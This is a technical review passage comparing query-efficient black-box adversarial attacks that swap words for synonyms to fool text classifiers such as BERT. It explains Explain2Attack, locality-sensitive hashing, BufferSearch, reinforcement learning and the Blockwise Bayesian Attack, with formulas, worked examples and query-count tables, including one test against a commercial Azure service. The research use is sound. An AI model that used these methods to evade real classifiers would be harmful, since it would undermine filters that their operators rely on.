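Explain2Attack needs none of the queries that TextFooler uses to rank words, about 215 for an average IMDB review. Against BERT on IMDB, however, it lowered the total only from 980.5 queries to 873.5, because it used the rest of the saved queries on extra replacements. It changed 22 words on average, compared with 18.7 for TextFooler.

By a rough calculation from the published figures, TextFooler used 215 queries on ranking and 765.5 on replacement, or about 41 for each changed word. Explain2Attack used all of its 873.5 queries on replacement, or about 40 for each changed word. Replacing a word took about the same number of queries in both attacks, but the selector's order made Explain2Attack replace more words. The extra replacements took 108 queries, about half of what the attack had saved on ranking.

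The table gives the same calculation for all eight tests in *Explain2Attack*, using each dataset's average length as the number of ranking queries. "Amazon" is a set of film reviews from the Amazon website.

| Victim model and test set | TextFooler queries | Explain2Attack queries | Ranking queries avoided | Extra replacement queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 980.5 | 873.5 | 215 | 108 | 18.7 → 22.0 |
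| Recurrent network, IMDB | 500.2 | 440.5 | 215 | 155 | 7.6 → 11.3 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 444.0 | 404.5 | 215 | 176 | 5.8 → 9.1 |
| Recurrent network, Amazon | 392.7 | 369.3 | 100 | 77 | 7.0 → 8.7 |
| Convolutional network, Amazon | 378.7 | 349.4 | 100 | 71 | 5.0 → 6.5 |
| BERT, MR | 181.6 | 184.1 | 20 | 22 | 4.2 → 4.8 |
| Recurrent network, MR | 117.5 | 114.2 | 20 | 17 | 2.5 → 2.9 |
| Convolutional network, MR | 112.8 | 108.7 | 20 | 16 | 2.3 → 2.8 |

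In every test, the poorer ranking added back at least half of the queries saved. On MR with BERT, it added more queries than were saved, so the attack needed slightly more than TextFooler. The largest relative saving was 12%, for the recurrent network on IMDB.

Explain2Attack had nearly the same success rate as TextFooler. BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 11.3% under Explain2Attack and to 11.9% under TextFooler. As in the random-order test by Yoo and colleagues, Explain2Attack could make up for a poor word ranking by changing more words.

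The selector's ranking is probably poorer partly because it uses no information about the victim model, and its training goal may also contribute. The selector is trained to pick words that are enough to predict the label, while an attacker needs words whose replacement changes the prediction. If a review contains fifteen harsh adjectives, any ten of them are enough to show that it is negative, so training does little to favor one set over another. After the attack replaces those ten, the other five still point to the same label.

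*Explain2Attack* also reports the number of queries per changed word, which fell from 52.5 to 39.7 for BERT on IMDB. This measure makes the attack look more efficient than it is, because changing more words lowers it. For BERT on MR, it fell from 43.5 to 38.6 even though the total number of queries rose.

### Training the selector on the victim model's outputs

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, tried to improve the word ranking by using the victim model's outputs to train the selector. They sent the victim model the texts of the other dataset and recorded its probabilities. The classifier trained with the selector then learned to predict these probabilities, rather than the dataset's labels, from the selected words. Training minimised the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the victim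 model's.

This reduced the number of queries in three of four tests. Against the convolutional network, the number fell from 402.5 to 345.6 on IMDB and from 351.7 to 337.8 on the Amazon reviews. Against the recurrent network, it fell from 368.7 to 336.0 on Amazon but rose from 440.2 to 652.7 on IMDB, where TextFooler needed only 500.2. The victim model's outputs can evidently lead to a worse ranking than ordinary labels, and Hossam and colleagues don't explain why.

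The average query counts leave out the queries used to label the surrogate's training data. For the attack on the convolutional network on IMDB, that data came from Yelp, which has 560,000 training reviews. Labelling all of them would take one query each. The surrogate saves 56.9 queries per text, so the attacker would have to attack about 9,800 texts to save as many queries as the labelling used. For the two Amazon tests, the training data came from IMDB, which has only 25,000 training reviews. The attacker would make up for labelling those after about 760 texts against the recurrent network and 1,800 against the convolutional one.

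A second version uses the victim model's outputs for 5,000 texts from its own test set. This takes only 5,000 queries, but the gains were smaller. Attacking the convolutional network on IMDB took 382.6 queries instead of 402.5, and attacking the recurrent network on Amazon took 357.2 instead of 368.7. In the other two tests, the number of queries rose slightly. Part of the problem may be that the training formula, as written, compares the classifier's prediction for a text from the other dataset with the victim model's output for a different text from the test set, which gives the selector little to learn from.

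An earlier attack also learned the replacements. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, trained one network to choose positions and another to choose new words from the 500 most frequent in the dataset. Once both networks are trained, the Gumbel Attack can alter a text without querying the victim model. Training them in a black-box setting takes many queries, though, because the attacker must mask each word in turn and try all 500 words at each chosen position for a sample of texts. For a 326-word review with five positions, that takes 326 + 2,500 = 2,826 queries. Yang and colleagues rate the Gumbel Attack's success as medium and their query-heavy Greedy Attack's as highest. Neither attack has to use synonyms, so their success rates aren't comparable with TextFooler's.

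### Attention scores and hashed synonyms

Maheshwary and colleagues combine a surrogate model with measurements on the victim model in their attack. The surrogate is an attention network, a classifier that gives each word a weight and relies most on the words with the largest weights. They train it on Yelp to attack a model trained on IMDB, and vice versa. One pass through the network gives a weight α_i for every word in the text.

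The second part of the score estimates how much a synonym could change the victim model's output. PWWS queries the model with every synonym. Maheshwary and colleagues instead group synonyms that produce nearly the same sentence and query only one from each group, because they assume that the synonyms in a group will have nearly the same effect.

To form the groups, they use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar items the same short code. A sentence encoder first turns each altered text into a vector u. The method then draws a random vector r and computes one bit:

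h_r(u) = 1 if r · u ≥ 0, and 0 if r · u < 0

The bit records which side of a random dividing plane the vector lies on. Vectors that point in similar directions usually lie on the same side. Five random vectors give a five-bit code, so a word's synonyms fall into at most 32 groups.

In an invented example, the vectors have two dimensions, and the two random vectors are r1 = (0.6, −0.8) and r2 = (0.8, 0.6). The text is "The service was great", and the attack considers four replacements for "great".

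| Replacement | Vector of the altered text | r1 · u | r2 · u | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.22 | 0.96 | 11 |
| superb | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.94 | 11 |
| big | (0.3, 0.9) | −0.54 | 0.78 | 01 |
| large | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.68 | 0.76 | 01 |

The four texts form two groups, so the attack makes two queries instead of four. Suppose it picks "superb" and "large" at random, and they lower the probability of the correct label by 0.03 and 0.30. The larger drop becomes the word's hashing score, P = 0.30. If the attention network gives "great" a weight of 0.4, the final score is

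score = α × P = 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12

The attack repeats this for every word that has synonyms and sorts the words by score. Only a few words reach the replacement stage, so the attack tests every synonym of each one, as TextFooler does.

Two similar texts can still get different codes. If θ is the angle between their vectors in radians, they share one bit with probability 1 − θ/π. For a cosine similarity of 0.95 this is 0.90, and the chance of sharing all five bits is 0.90^5, or about 59%. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore hash the texts 15 times with new random vectors and keep the round with the fewest groups. They cite a bound of (1 − P^d)^L on the error rate, where P is the probability of sharing a bit, d is the number of bits and L is the number of rounds. Here the bound is about two in a million, which is the chance that the two texts are separated in all 15 rounds. The attack uses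 the groups from only one round, so similar texts are probably separated far more often than that, though this only wastes queries.

The assumption behind the groups is also open to doubt. Synonym attacks work because classifiers sometimes give very different outputs for sentences with nearly the same meaning. A group may contain one synonym that would change the label and several that would do nothing, so a random pick can miss the useful one and give the word too low a score.

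### How many queries the hashing attack saves

In PWWS's search space, the attack reduced queries against BERT on IMDB by 64%, from 1,583.9 to 562.9. The success rate fell from 97.5% to 96.4%, and the share of changed words rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. In TextFooler's search space, queries fell by 34%, from 1,130.4 to 750, and the success rate fell from 98.8% to 98.4%. The share of changed words also fell, from 9.0% to 6.9%, although on Yelp the attack changed more words than TextFooler did.

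The abstract gives an average saving of 75%. That average covers four attacks, including the genetic attack and the particle swarm, which used 7,945 and 81,351 queries per text against BERT on IMDB. TextFooler is a more demanding comparison at 1,130 queries, which is close to the high count from 2019. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* reports a rerun in which the hashing attack took 557 queries and PWWS took 1,672, which supports the saving over PWWS. With word-vector synonyms, however, the hashing attack took 770 queries and TextFooler only about 710. The two attacks ran under different settings, so this doesn't prove that TextFooler needs fewer queries, but the 34% saving over TextFooler looks unreliable.

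Limited to 1,000 queries per text, the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues fooled BERT and a recurrent network on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best earlier attack did. The test used the search space of PWWS, in which PWWS itself needs more than 1,000 queries on average.

### Ranking compared with random order

Maheshwary and colleagues also removed each part of the ranking in turn. The table gives their results for BERT in the PWWS search space.

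| Ranking | IMDB success | IMDB words changed | IMDB queries | Yelp success | Yelp words changed | Yelp queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 13.3% | 507.9 | 87.3% | 15.0% | 305.9 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851.3 | 91.0% | 11.0% | 550.0 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 694.9 | 90.2% | 10.2% | 475.2 |
| Attention × hashing | 96.4% | 7.5% | 562.9 | 92.6% | 9.8% | 366.2 |

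Random order used the fewest queries on both datasets. On IMDB, the full ranking used 55 more queries, but it raised the success rate by about six percentage points and changed about 16 words in an average review instead of 29. Ranking is therefore useful in this attack mainly because it improves success and keeps the text closer to the original.

Random order has no ranking stage, so all its queries went to replacing words, at about 18 per changed word. At that rate, the full attack would need about 286 queries to change 16 words, leaving 277 of its 563 queries for ranking. By this rough estimate, the better order avoided about 222 replacement queries, slightly fewer than the ranking used.

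Ranking words by attention alone used 343 more queries on IMDB than random order, even though it changed fewer words and attention weights need no queries to the victim model. Adjectives and verbs may have more synonyms to test than an average word, which could explain part of the difference. The attention-only version may also have still queried synonyms while ranking. Maheshwary and colleagues say that hashing saves queries by removing near-duplicates, which it could do only if the version without hashing had queried them. Either way, the figure probably overstates how many queries an attack ranked purely by a surrogate model would use.

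### Keyword extractors

An attacker can also rank words without training a network on labelled data. *A query-efficient black-box adversarial attack on text classification Deep Neural Networks* (Yadollahi, 2022) presents EQFooler, an attack built around keyword extractors. These programs pick out the main terms of a document without querying the victim model.

EQFooler has four variants, which differ in their extractor and in how they score words. The best variant uses RAKE, an extractor that splits a text at common words and punctuation and favours words found in longer phrases. This variant left the victim model with lower accuracy, changed a smaller share of words and needed fewer queries than the other three. Yadollahi reports that EQFooler is as powerful as leading attacks but needs fewer queries.

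Keyword ranking should work better for attacking topic classifiers than opinion classifiers, because keywords describe what a text is about. In a news item, "central bank interest rates" is both a likely keyword phrase and good evidence for the business label. In a film review, an extractor may pick "science fiction thriller" even though the classification depends on "dull".

In the more recent *Strongly concealed adversarial attack against text classification models with limited queries*, Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) use context to select all the words to change in one step, without querying the victim model. A trained generator then produces the replacements. They report a high success rate and fewer queries on long texts.

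### When a ranking carries over to another dataset

A word ranking transfers to the victim model more easily than a complete attack, because the surrogate model only has to put the words in a useful order. An attacker who builds the whole altered text on a surrogate needs both models to make the same mistakes. A ranking can be useful even when a word points to different labels in the two models. For example, "unpredictable" may praise a thriller and criticise a restaurant, but it should rank high in both reviews because it affects the label in each.

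Words that occur mainly in one kind of text are harder to rank. Restaurant reviews often contain "soggy" but rarely "miscast", so a selector trained on them may give "miscast" a low score in a film review. The method depends on the two datasets sharing the words that decide the label. Reviews of films and businesses share many of them. A dataset of news topics would be a poor choice for ranking the words of a film review, because the words that decide a news topic, such as "striker" and "parliament", don't indicate whether someone enjoyed a film.

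The published tests cover only favourable cases. All the results in *Explain2Attack* come from English reviews labelled positive or negative. Maheshwary and colleagues also tested entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but both of their datasets were made for that task. In the entailment tests against BERT, their attack used 66 queries and succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 190 queries and 96.8% for PWWS. In TextFooler's search space the saving was smaller, from 113 queries to 100.

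Similar subject matter doesn't reliably identify the best dataset. For attacks on IMDB classifiers, Amazon film reviews seem a closer match than Yelp's business reviews, but *Explain2Attack* lists Yelp as the best choice against BERT and the convolutional network, and Amazon only against the recurrent network. The paper reports results for the best dataset in each case, which an attacker could identify only by running trial attacks on the victim model. The average query savings in practice could therefore be smaller than the published ones. Changing the surrogate model's design also changed the attack's success.

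Querying the victim model with even a few synonyms can correct some of these errors. In the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, a word that the attention network overrates drops down the list if none of the queried synonyms affects the victim model's output. This works less well for words that the network underrates. Because the attack multiplies the two scores, a word with an attention weight near zero stays near the bottom even if replacing it would change the label.

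## Learning from the queries made during the attack

When TextFooler tests 30 replacements for "awful", it keeps the best one and discards the other 29 results. If the next review also contains "awful", the attack tests the same 30 words again, including those that made no difference the first time. It also wastes information within a single text, because it never returns to a word it has already dealt with.

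Several later attacks store the results of their queries, including the failed ones, and use them to choose the next query. Some carry these results over from one text to the next, which mainly helps an attacker with many texts to alter. Others use only results from the current text.

### BufferSearch's table of past replacements

In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues keep TextFooler's deletion ranking and add a table to its replacement stage. Each time the attack tries a replacement, it records the original word, the replacement, the text's correct label, and how much the replacement lowered that label's probability. The table carries over between texts, so common words soon have several measurements for each replacement.

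When a word first comes up with a given label, the attack tests all its candidates, of which there can be up to 50. On later occasions it consults the table:

1. It sorts the candidates by the average drop they have caused so far.
2. It takes the candidate 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. For a word with 30 candidates, this is the ninth.
3. It compares every candidate's past drops with the benchmark's in a statistical test.
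4. It queries the victim model only with candidates that pass the test.

The test is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose measurements may vary by different amounts. For a candidate c and the benchmark b, it computes

t = (mean_c − mean_b) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_b²/n_b)

where s² is the variance of the recorded drops and n is the number of them. A candidate passes if t exceeds a threshold set by the significance level, which is 0.3 here, much laxer than the 0.05 common in science.

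Suppose the benchmark for "awful" is "horrendous", with past drops of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The candidate "dire" has drops of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which gives t = 3.67. This is above the threshold of about 0.57, so the attack queries it again. The candidate "frightful" has drops of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.22. Its average is slightly higher than the benchmark's, but its results vary so much that t is only 0.31, and the attack skips it. Since only candidates with a higher average than the benchmark can pass, the attack tests at most eight of the 30.

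The procedure has two weak points. Estimating a variance requires at least two measurements, so the test can't work properly until a word has come up twice. A candidate that fails the test also gets no new measurements, so poor results in its first few texts may exclude it permanently, even if it would work well in others.

Across nine tests, BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. The savings ranged from 22%, against a convolutional network on IMDB, to 47%, against a recurrent network on MR. Against BERT, queries fell from 145 to 86 on MR, from 502 to 347 on Yelp and from 694 to 502 on IMDB. The attack was slightly weaker. It reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 10.5%, compared with 9.5% for TextFooler, and the perturbation rate rose from 17.7% to 18.1%.

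Assuming ranking takes one query per word, the table reduced the replacement queries against BERT by 40% to 47%. Skipping at least 22 of every 30 candidates would save over 70%, but the actual saving is smaller because the attack still tests every candidate for new words and changes slightly more words. The table doesn't reduce ranking queries, which make up over 40% of the remaining queries on IMDB.

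Lv and colleagues filled the table in advance using 1,000 to 10,000 other texts, and the larger tables improved results only slightly. They also tested an attack based on random sampling, which needs far fewer queries. Against BERT on IMDB, it used 125 queries per text but left accuracy at 62.8%, compared with 11.7% for BufferSearch. It also changed 10.7% of the words, compared with 4.2% for BufferSearch.

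### Fitting a model to failed queries

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, use past queries in both stages. They rank words with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. They fit the regression to the texts already sent to the victim model, to predict whether each one changed the label. The attack ranks the words in the first text by deletion, as TextFooler does. After that, it ranks words by their regression weights, which requires no queries, and refits the regression as new results come in.

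It isn't obvious that this should give a good ranking. A successful query contains the new word and no longer contains the word it replaced, so the regression mainly gives weight to the replacements. Li and Yang represent words of similar meaning by similar vectors, so the original words probably get some of this weight too. Each text also yields many failures and at most one success, so a word may get a high weight simply because it occurs in texts that are easy to attack.

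In the replacement stage, the attack uses the direction in which a successful change moved a word's vector. Suppose that replacing "great" with "decent" lowered the probability of the positive label more than any other change so far. In an invented two-dimensional example, "great" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "decent" is at (0.5, 0.7), so the direction is (−0.3, 0.1). The next word is "lovely", at (0.7, 0.5). The move from "lovely" to "nice", at (0.4, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that direction, while the move to "gorgeous", at (0.9, 0.5), has a similarity of −0.95. The attack therefore tests "nice" and skips "gorgeous". The greedy version takes the 100 nearest neighbours of each word and tests the 30 whose direction matches best.

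The abstract reports a 3- to 30-fold reduction in queries, but the reduction depends heavily on which attack the method is added to. The table gives the results against BERT.

| Test set | Greedy, queries | Greedy, accuracy left | Genetic, queries | Genetic, accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1,134 → 404 | 13.6% → 13.4% | 6,493 → 212 | 45.7% → 13.6% |
| Yelp | 827 → 471 | 6.6% → 2.7% | 6,137 → 187 | 31.0% → 9.4% |
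| AG News | 357 → 188 | 12.5% → 12.2% | 3,495 → 177 | 51.0% → 21.5% |

Li and Yang's improved version of TextFooler, the greedy attack, needed 1.8 to 2.8 times fewer queries than the original, but this comparison uses the high TextFooler counts from 2019. A later rerun of the original needed 460 queries on Yelp, fewer than the 471 Li and Yang report for their version. On IMDB and AG News, their version would still use 43% and 45% fewer queries than the rerun.

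The reductions of 20 to 33 times are all for genetic search, and learning may not fully explain them. Li and Yang took the query counts for the ordinary genetic attack from an earlier paper and ran their own version with a population of about five texts. The original attack by Alzantot and colleagues used 60. Li and Yang didn't test the small population without the learned ranking, so the effect of population size is unknown.

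In the greedy attack on IMDB, the learned ranking alone cut queries from 1,134 to 430, the direction rule alone cut them to 829, and the two together cut them to 404. Skipping the deletion ranking can account for only about 215 of the 704 queries that the learned ranking saved. The rest must have been saved in the replacement stage, even though the attack changed more words (8.7% instead of 6.1%). The regression learns from actual replacements, so it may rank words with no useful synonym lower than deletion does, which would avoid the needless tests that a two-stage attack makes on them.

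### An attack based on reinforcement learning

*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to choose the actions that earn higher rewards.

The attack keeps one set of probabilities for choosing which words to replace and another for choosing each word's replacement from its candidates. At first, all words are equally likely, and so are all the candidates for a word. In each round, the attack samples at most a quarter of the words in the text, samples a candidate for each, and makes the replacements one at a time, querying the victim model after each one. If the label changes, it stops. Otherwise, it updates the probabilities and starts another round from the original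 text.

The reward r_t after step t is the total drop in the correct label's probability since the original text. Because an early replacement can prepare the way for later ones, each step also receives a discounted share of the rewards that follow:

G_t = r_t + 0.4 r_(t+1) + 0.4² r_(t+2) + …

Suppose a round replaces three words, and the total drop is 0.05 after the first replacement, 0.30 after the second and 0.35 after the third. The credits are then 0.23, 0.44 and 0.35. The second replacement caused most of the drop and gets the most credit. The third gets more credit than it deserves, because it added only 0.05 to the drop. Later rounds draw the words in a different order, so these errors should even out, but that takes more queries.

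The table gives the average number of queries used by three earlier attacks and by the reinforcement-learning attack with the same candidates. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and MNLI is an entailment dataset. The texts had 10 to 100 words, and each attack could use at most 1,000 queries, or 300 against the commercial service.

| Earlier attack | SST-2, ALBERT | AG News, XLNet | MNLI, RoBERTa | SST-2, Microsoft Azure |
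|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 366 → 84 | 640 → 78 | 228 → 48 | 28 → 18 |
| PWWS | 101 → 93 | 173 → 153 | 86 → 47 | 100 → 58 |
| Particle swarm | 178 → 81 | 212 → 93 | 72 → 39 | 65 → 54 |

The attack also had a higher success rate than the earlier attacks in every test. It used far fewer queries than genetic search. It used 9% and 11% fewer than PWWS, the only greedy attack in the comparison, in two of the four tests and more than 40% fewer in the other two. The comparison doesn't include TextFooler, which usually needs far fewer queries than PWWS.

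Zang and colleagues describe their attack as learning from its history, which in the soft-label setting covers only the text under attack. Each text gets its own probabilities, which don't help with the next one. Zang and colleagues tried starting from a pretrained policy, but the gain was too small to justify the extra time. Learning carries over between texts only when the victim model returns labels without scores, in which case the attack starts from probabilities trained against a freely available BERT classifier. According to Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) in *OASIS*, TextHacker, another attack for the label-only setting, keeps a table of word importance and updates it from past edits and label changes.

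*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) uses a reward to fine-tune a model that writes the altered texts. It reports 85.5% success on film reviews with 48 queries per text, compared with 67.7% for an established attack that used 52. The 48 queries also yield several altered texts, whereas the other attacks stop at one. This count excludes any queries made during training.

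### Predicting the result of a query

The attacks described so far store averages, weights or probabilities. The Blockwise Bayesian Attack, which Lee, Moon and colleagues introduced in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, uses its past queries to predict the result of any new one. It then sends the query that looks most promising. Researchers use this approach, called Bayesian optimisation, for problems in which each measurement takes a lot of time or money.

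The quantity it predicts is the attack objective, the victim model's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one:

L(s) = max over wrong labels y′ of f_y′(s) − f_y(s)

For a correctly classified text, L is negative. The attack succeeds when L reaches zero.

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a quantity at new points from measurements at similar points. It also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, which is small near existing measurements and large far from them. In this attack it serves as the surrogate model. For a new text s, it gives

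predicted value = η + kᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ (y − η)

variance = k(s, s) − kᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k

Here y lists the measured objectives, η is their assumed average, k lists the similarities between s and the texts already queried, K holds the similarities among those texts, and σ_n² allows for noise. The prediction starts from the average and moves towards the results for the most similar texts.

Everything therefore depends on how the model measures similarity. Lee and colleagues use

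k(s, s′) = σ_f² × ∏ exp(−1[w_i ≠ w′_i] / β_i)

where the product runs over all positions in the text. The term 1[w_i ≠ w′_i] is 1 if the two texts have different words at position i, and 0 if they have the same word. Each difference multiplies the similarity by exp(−1/β_i). The number β_i is called the length-scale of the position. With a length-scale of 5, a different word reduces the similarity only to 82%, so the model expects nearly the same result from both texts. With a length-scale of 0.5, it reduces the similarity to 14%, and the two results may differ widely. The inverse, 1/β_i, is thus a measure of word importance.

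After each batch of queries, the attack adjusts the length-scales to make the observed results more probable, while a prior limits how much they change when there is little evidence. Its estimates of word importance can so change during the attack, unlike TextFooler's fixed ranking. The similarity measure ignores what words mean, treating "dire" and "dreadful" as no more alike than "dire" and "mediocre". The attack therefore has to use query results to estimate which replacements have similar effects.

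### A two-word example

For example, the victim model might correctly label the review "Awful service" as negative, with L = −4. To keep the calculation simple, we fix the average η at −3, set the variance σ_f² to 1 and ignore noise. Before any alteration, both positions have a length-scale of 1.5, the most probable value under the prior, and so an importance of 0.67.

The attack first queries "Dire service", and L rises to −2. The two texts differ only in the first word, but their values of L differ widely. Such a large difference is more probable if the texts are less similar, so the importance of the first position rises from 0.67 to 0.82. The importance of the second position doesn't change, because both texts have "service" there. If L had stayed at −4, the importance of the first position would have fallen to 0.60.

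Next, the attack queries "Awful assistance" and gets −4, the same as the original. The importance of the second position falls from 0.67 to 0.60. In practice, the attack also re-estimates the average and the variances, and takes only three small optimisation steps after each batch, so the values change more gradually.

To choose the next query, the attack needs to balance high predictions against high uncertainty. An acquisition function does this by giving every possible query a score. Lee and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which a text would beat the best result so far, counting any text that does worse as zero:

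EI(s) = E[max(L(s) − L_best, 0)]

The best result so far is −2, for "Dire service". The attack considers only texts that differ from the best one by one word. The table shows three of them.

| Possible next query | Predicted L | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dire help | −2.52 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Dire assistance | −2.65 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Dreadful service | −3.00 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

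All three predictions are below −2, but each text could turn out better than predicted. "Dire help" has the highest expected improvement. It keeps the replacement that worked and tries a new word in the second position, where "assistance" brought no improvement. The model predicts that "Dreadful service" would lose half the gain from "dire", because the first position now counts as important.

### Handling long texts and reducing the changes

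A Gaussian process works well with few positions and few measurements, and a review of several hundred words has too many of both. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the text into blocks of 40 words. The complete attack works as follows:

1. Delete each block in turn and measure how much L changes. A 240-word review has six blocks, so this takes six queries, compared with 240 for deletion ranking.
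2. Start with the most important block. Query some random alterations within it, then fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Find the 100 texts with the highest expected improvement, choose four that differ enough from one another, and query them. Refit the model and repeat until the block's query budget runs out.
4. Move on to the next block, keeping the best text found so far.
5. After the last block, re-rank all the blocks by the total importance of their words, Σ 1/β_i, and go through them again.
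6. As soon as a text changes the label, stop the search and try to reduce the number of changed words.

The budget for a block equals the number of substitutes available in it, so blocks with more choices get more queries.

Choosing four different texts matters because the four highest-scoring texts are often near-copies that would give the same information. Against a recurrent network on AG News, the varied batches succeeded on 83.2% of texts with 86 queries, before the final step that reduces the number of changes. Taking the four highest-scoring texts succeeded on 74.3% with 127 queries. Against BERT, the benefit was small. The varied batches succeeded on 77.4% with 124 queries, compared with 75.9% with 133 queries for the four highest-scoring texts.

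For each block, the model uses only the queries made in that block, because queries made in other blocks provide no information about its words. If there are many of these queries, the attack picks a spread-out sample. It starts from a random text and repeatedly adds the text that differs from its nearest neighbour in the sample by the most words.

The search for a label change does not take into account how many words it changes, so it often changes more than necessary. The final stage looks for texts that still fool the victim model with fewer changes, again using the Gaussian process to choose them. It stops after a set number of queries without success. This limit ranged from 20 to 200 in the experiments.

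Reducing the changes to the text often takes more queries than the search itself. Against BERT on MR, with WordNet candidates, the attack needed 25 queries on average for the search and another 69 to reduce the changes. On AG News, it used 124 for the search and 93 for the reduction. An attacker who accepts a more heavily altered text could save many queries by skipping this final stage.

### Why the search space is larger

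A greedy attack settles one word before it moves to the next. If position i has |C_i| options, counting the original word, the number of different texts that the attack can test in one run is

Σ |C_i| − l + 1

for a text of l positions. With 20 words and five substitutes each, this is 120 − 20 + 1 = 101 texts. The Blockwise Bayesian Attack can go back to a word and change it again, so in principle it can reach every combination. The number of combinations is the product of the |C_i|, in this case the 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, from the earlier calculation.

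The attack queries only a tiny part of this space, and its advantage is that it can revise a choice. Suppose "dire" lowers the score of the correct label more than "dreadful" does, but only "dreadful" changes the label when combined with a new word later in the review. A greedy attack picks "dire" and never finds the combination. Genetic and particle-swarm attacks can find it too, but they have no model to predict which combinations are worth testing.

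### Results against greedy attacks

Lee and colleagues compared their Blockwise Bayesian Attack with each baseline on 500 texts, using the baseline's own candidate sets. The table gives the results against BERT, with the baseline's figure first. "Hashing" is the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues, here with WordNet candidates.

| Test set | Baseline | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
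| MR | PWWS | 82.0% → 88.3% | 15.0% → 14.6% | 143 → 94 |
| MR | TextFooler | 89.2% → 95.7% | 20.0% → 16.9% | 115 → 67 |
| AG News | PWWS | 57.1% → 77.4% | 18.3% → 17.8% | 367 → 217 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 84.7% → 96.0% | 24.9% → 18.9% | 346 → 154 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 94.3% → 99.2% | 7.6% → 7.4% | 1,036 → 486 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 93.5% → 99.8% | 11.1% → 9.6% | 461 → 319 |
| Yelp | Hashing | 92.6% → 98.8% | 9.5% → 8.8% | 389 → 271 |
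| IMDB | PWWS | 97.6% → 99.6% | 4.5% → 4.1% | 1,672 → 449 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 99.1% → 99.6% | 8.6% → 6.1% | 712 → 339 |
| IMDB | Hashing | 96.3% → 98.9% | 5.3% → 4.8% | 557 → 372 |

The new attack did better on all three measures in every row. It used 31% to 55% fewer queries than TextFooler. The baseline counts are the lower ones from the 2022 rerun, which makes this a fairer test than many others. Failed attacks use the most queries, so part of the reduction could come from failing less often. On AG News, however, the new attack also used fewer queries on the 262 texts that both it and PWWS attacked successfully, averaging 154 compared with 311 for PWWS.

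The reduction in queries was smaller against some larger victim models. With TextFooler's candidates on IMDB, queries fell by 15% against BERT-large (from 660 to 559) and by 19% against XLNet-large (from 789 to 638), compared with 52% against the standard BERT.

The three measures also depend on how long the attack spends reducing the number of words it changes, and Lee and colleagues set this limit separately for each comparison. On Yelp with WordNet candidates, they allowed 200 queries without progress when the baseline was PWWS, which changes few words, and 50 when it was the hashing attack. Their method used 486 queries and changed 7.4% of the words with the limit of 200, and used 271 queries and changed 8.8% with the limit of 50. With a single limit, it might not have beaten both baselines on every measure.

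BufferSearch needs only a table and a t-test, rather than the Gaussian process used by the Bayesian attack. Compared with the TextFooler counts in its own paper, it used 40% fewer queries on MR and 31% fewer on Yelp, almost the same as the Bayesian attack's reductions of 42% and 31%. On IMDB, it used only 28% fewer, compared with 52% for the Bayesian attack, probably because the Bayesian attack also avoids ranking every word by deletion. In all these tests, the Bayesian attack changed fewer words than TextFooler, while BufferSearch changed slightly more.

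*SEP-Attack*, a later paper by other researchers, limited every query-based attack to 100 queries per text. The Blockwise Bayesian Attack fooled BERT on 61.7% of texts from MR, 40.5% from AG News, 44.0% from Yelp and 45.4% from IMDB, compared with 47.1%, 18.8%, 14.8% and 7.1% for TextFooler. TextFooler can't finish ranking the words of an average IMDB review in 100 queries, while the Bayesian attack needs about six to rank the blocks. TextBugger, which changes characters as well as words, did slightly better than the Bayesian attack on Yelp, with 45.9%.

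### The computing time it adds

Every prediction requires the inverse of the matrix K, and the work grows with the cube of the number of past queries. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 makes each fit take about 1,000 times as much computation. Fitting the model only to a sample from one block, capped at a fixed number of queries, removes this growth. The time needed to re-rank the blocks still grows, but only linearly with the number of past queries.

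Lee and colleagues timed the attack on a 641-word Yelp review and found that blocks and sampling reduced the time substantially. Their graph covers up to 10,000 queries, with a time axis that reaches 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for a single text. Few attacks need that many queries. On AG News with HowNet candidates, however, the Bayesian attack averaged 5,176 queries against BERT, so running time can be a problem even with short texts. The particle swarm needed 65,860 in the same test.

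In more typical cases, the time saved by making fewer queries can make up for the added computation. Against XLNet-large on Yelp, the Bayesian attack found altered texts faster than PWWS because it made 485 queries to a large model instead of 1,107. The saving is smaller compared with TextFooler, which needed 635 queries against the same model, while the Bayesian attack with TextFooler's candidates needed 475. This leaves much less time for the Gaussian process. With a small victim model that runs almost instantly, a greedy attack could well be faster.

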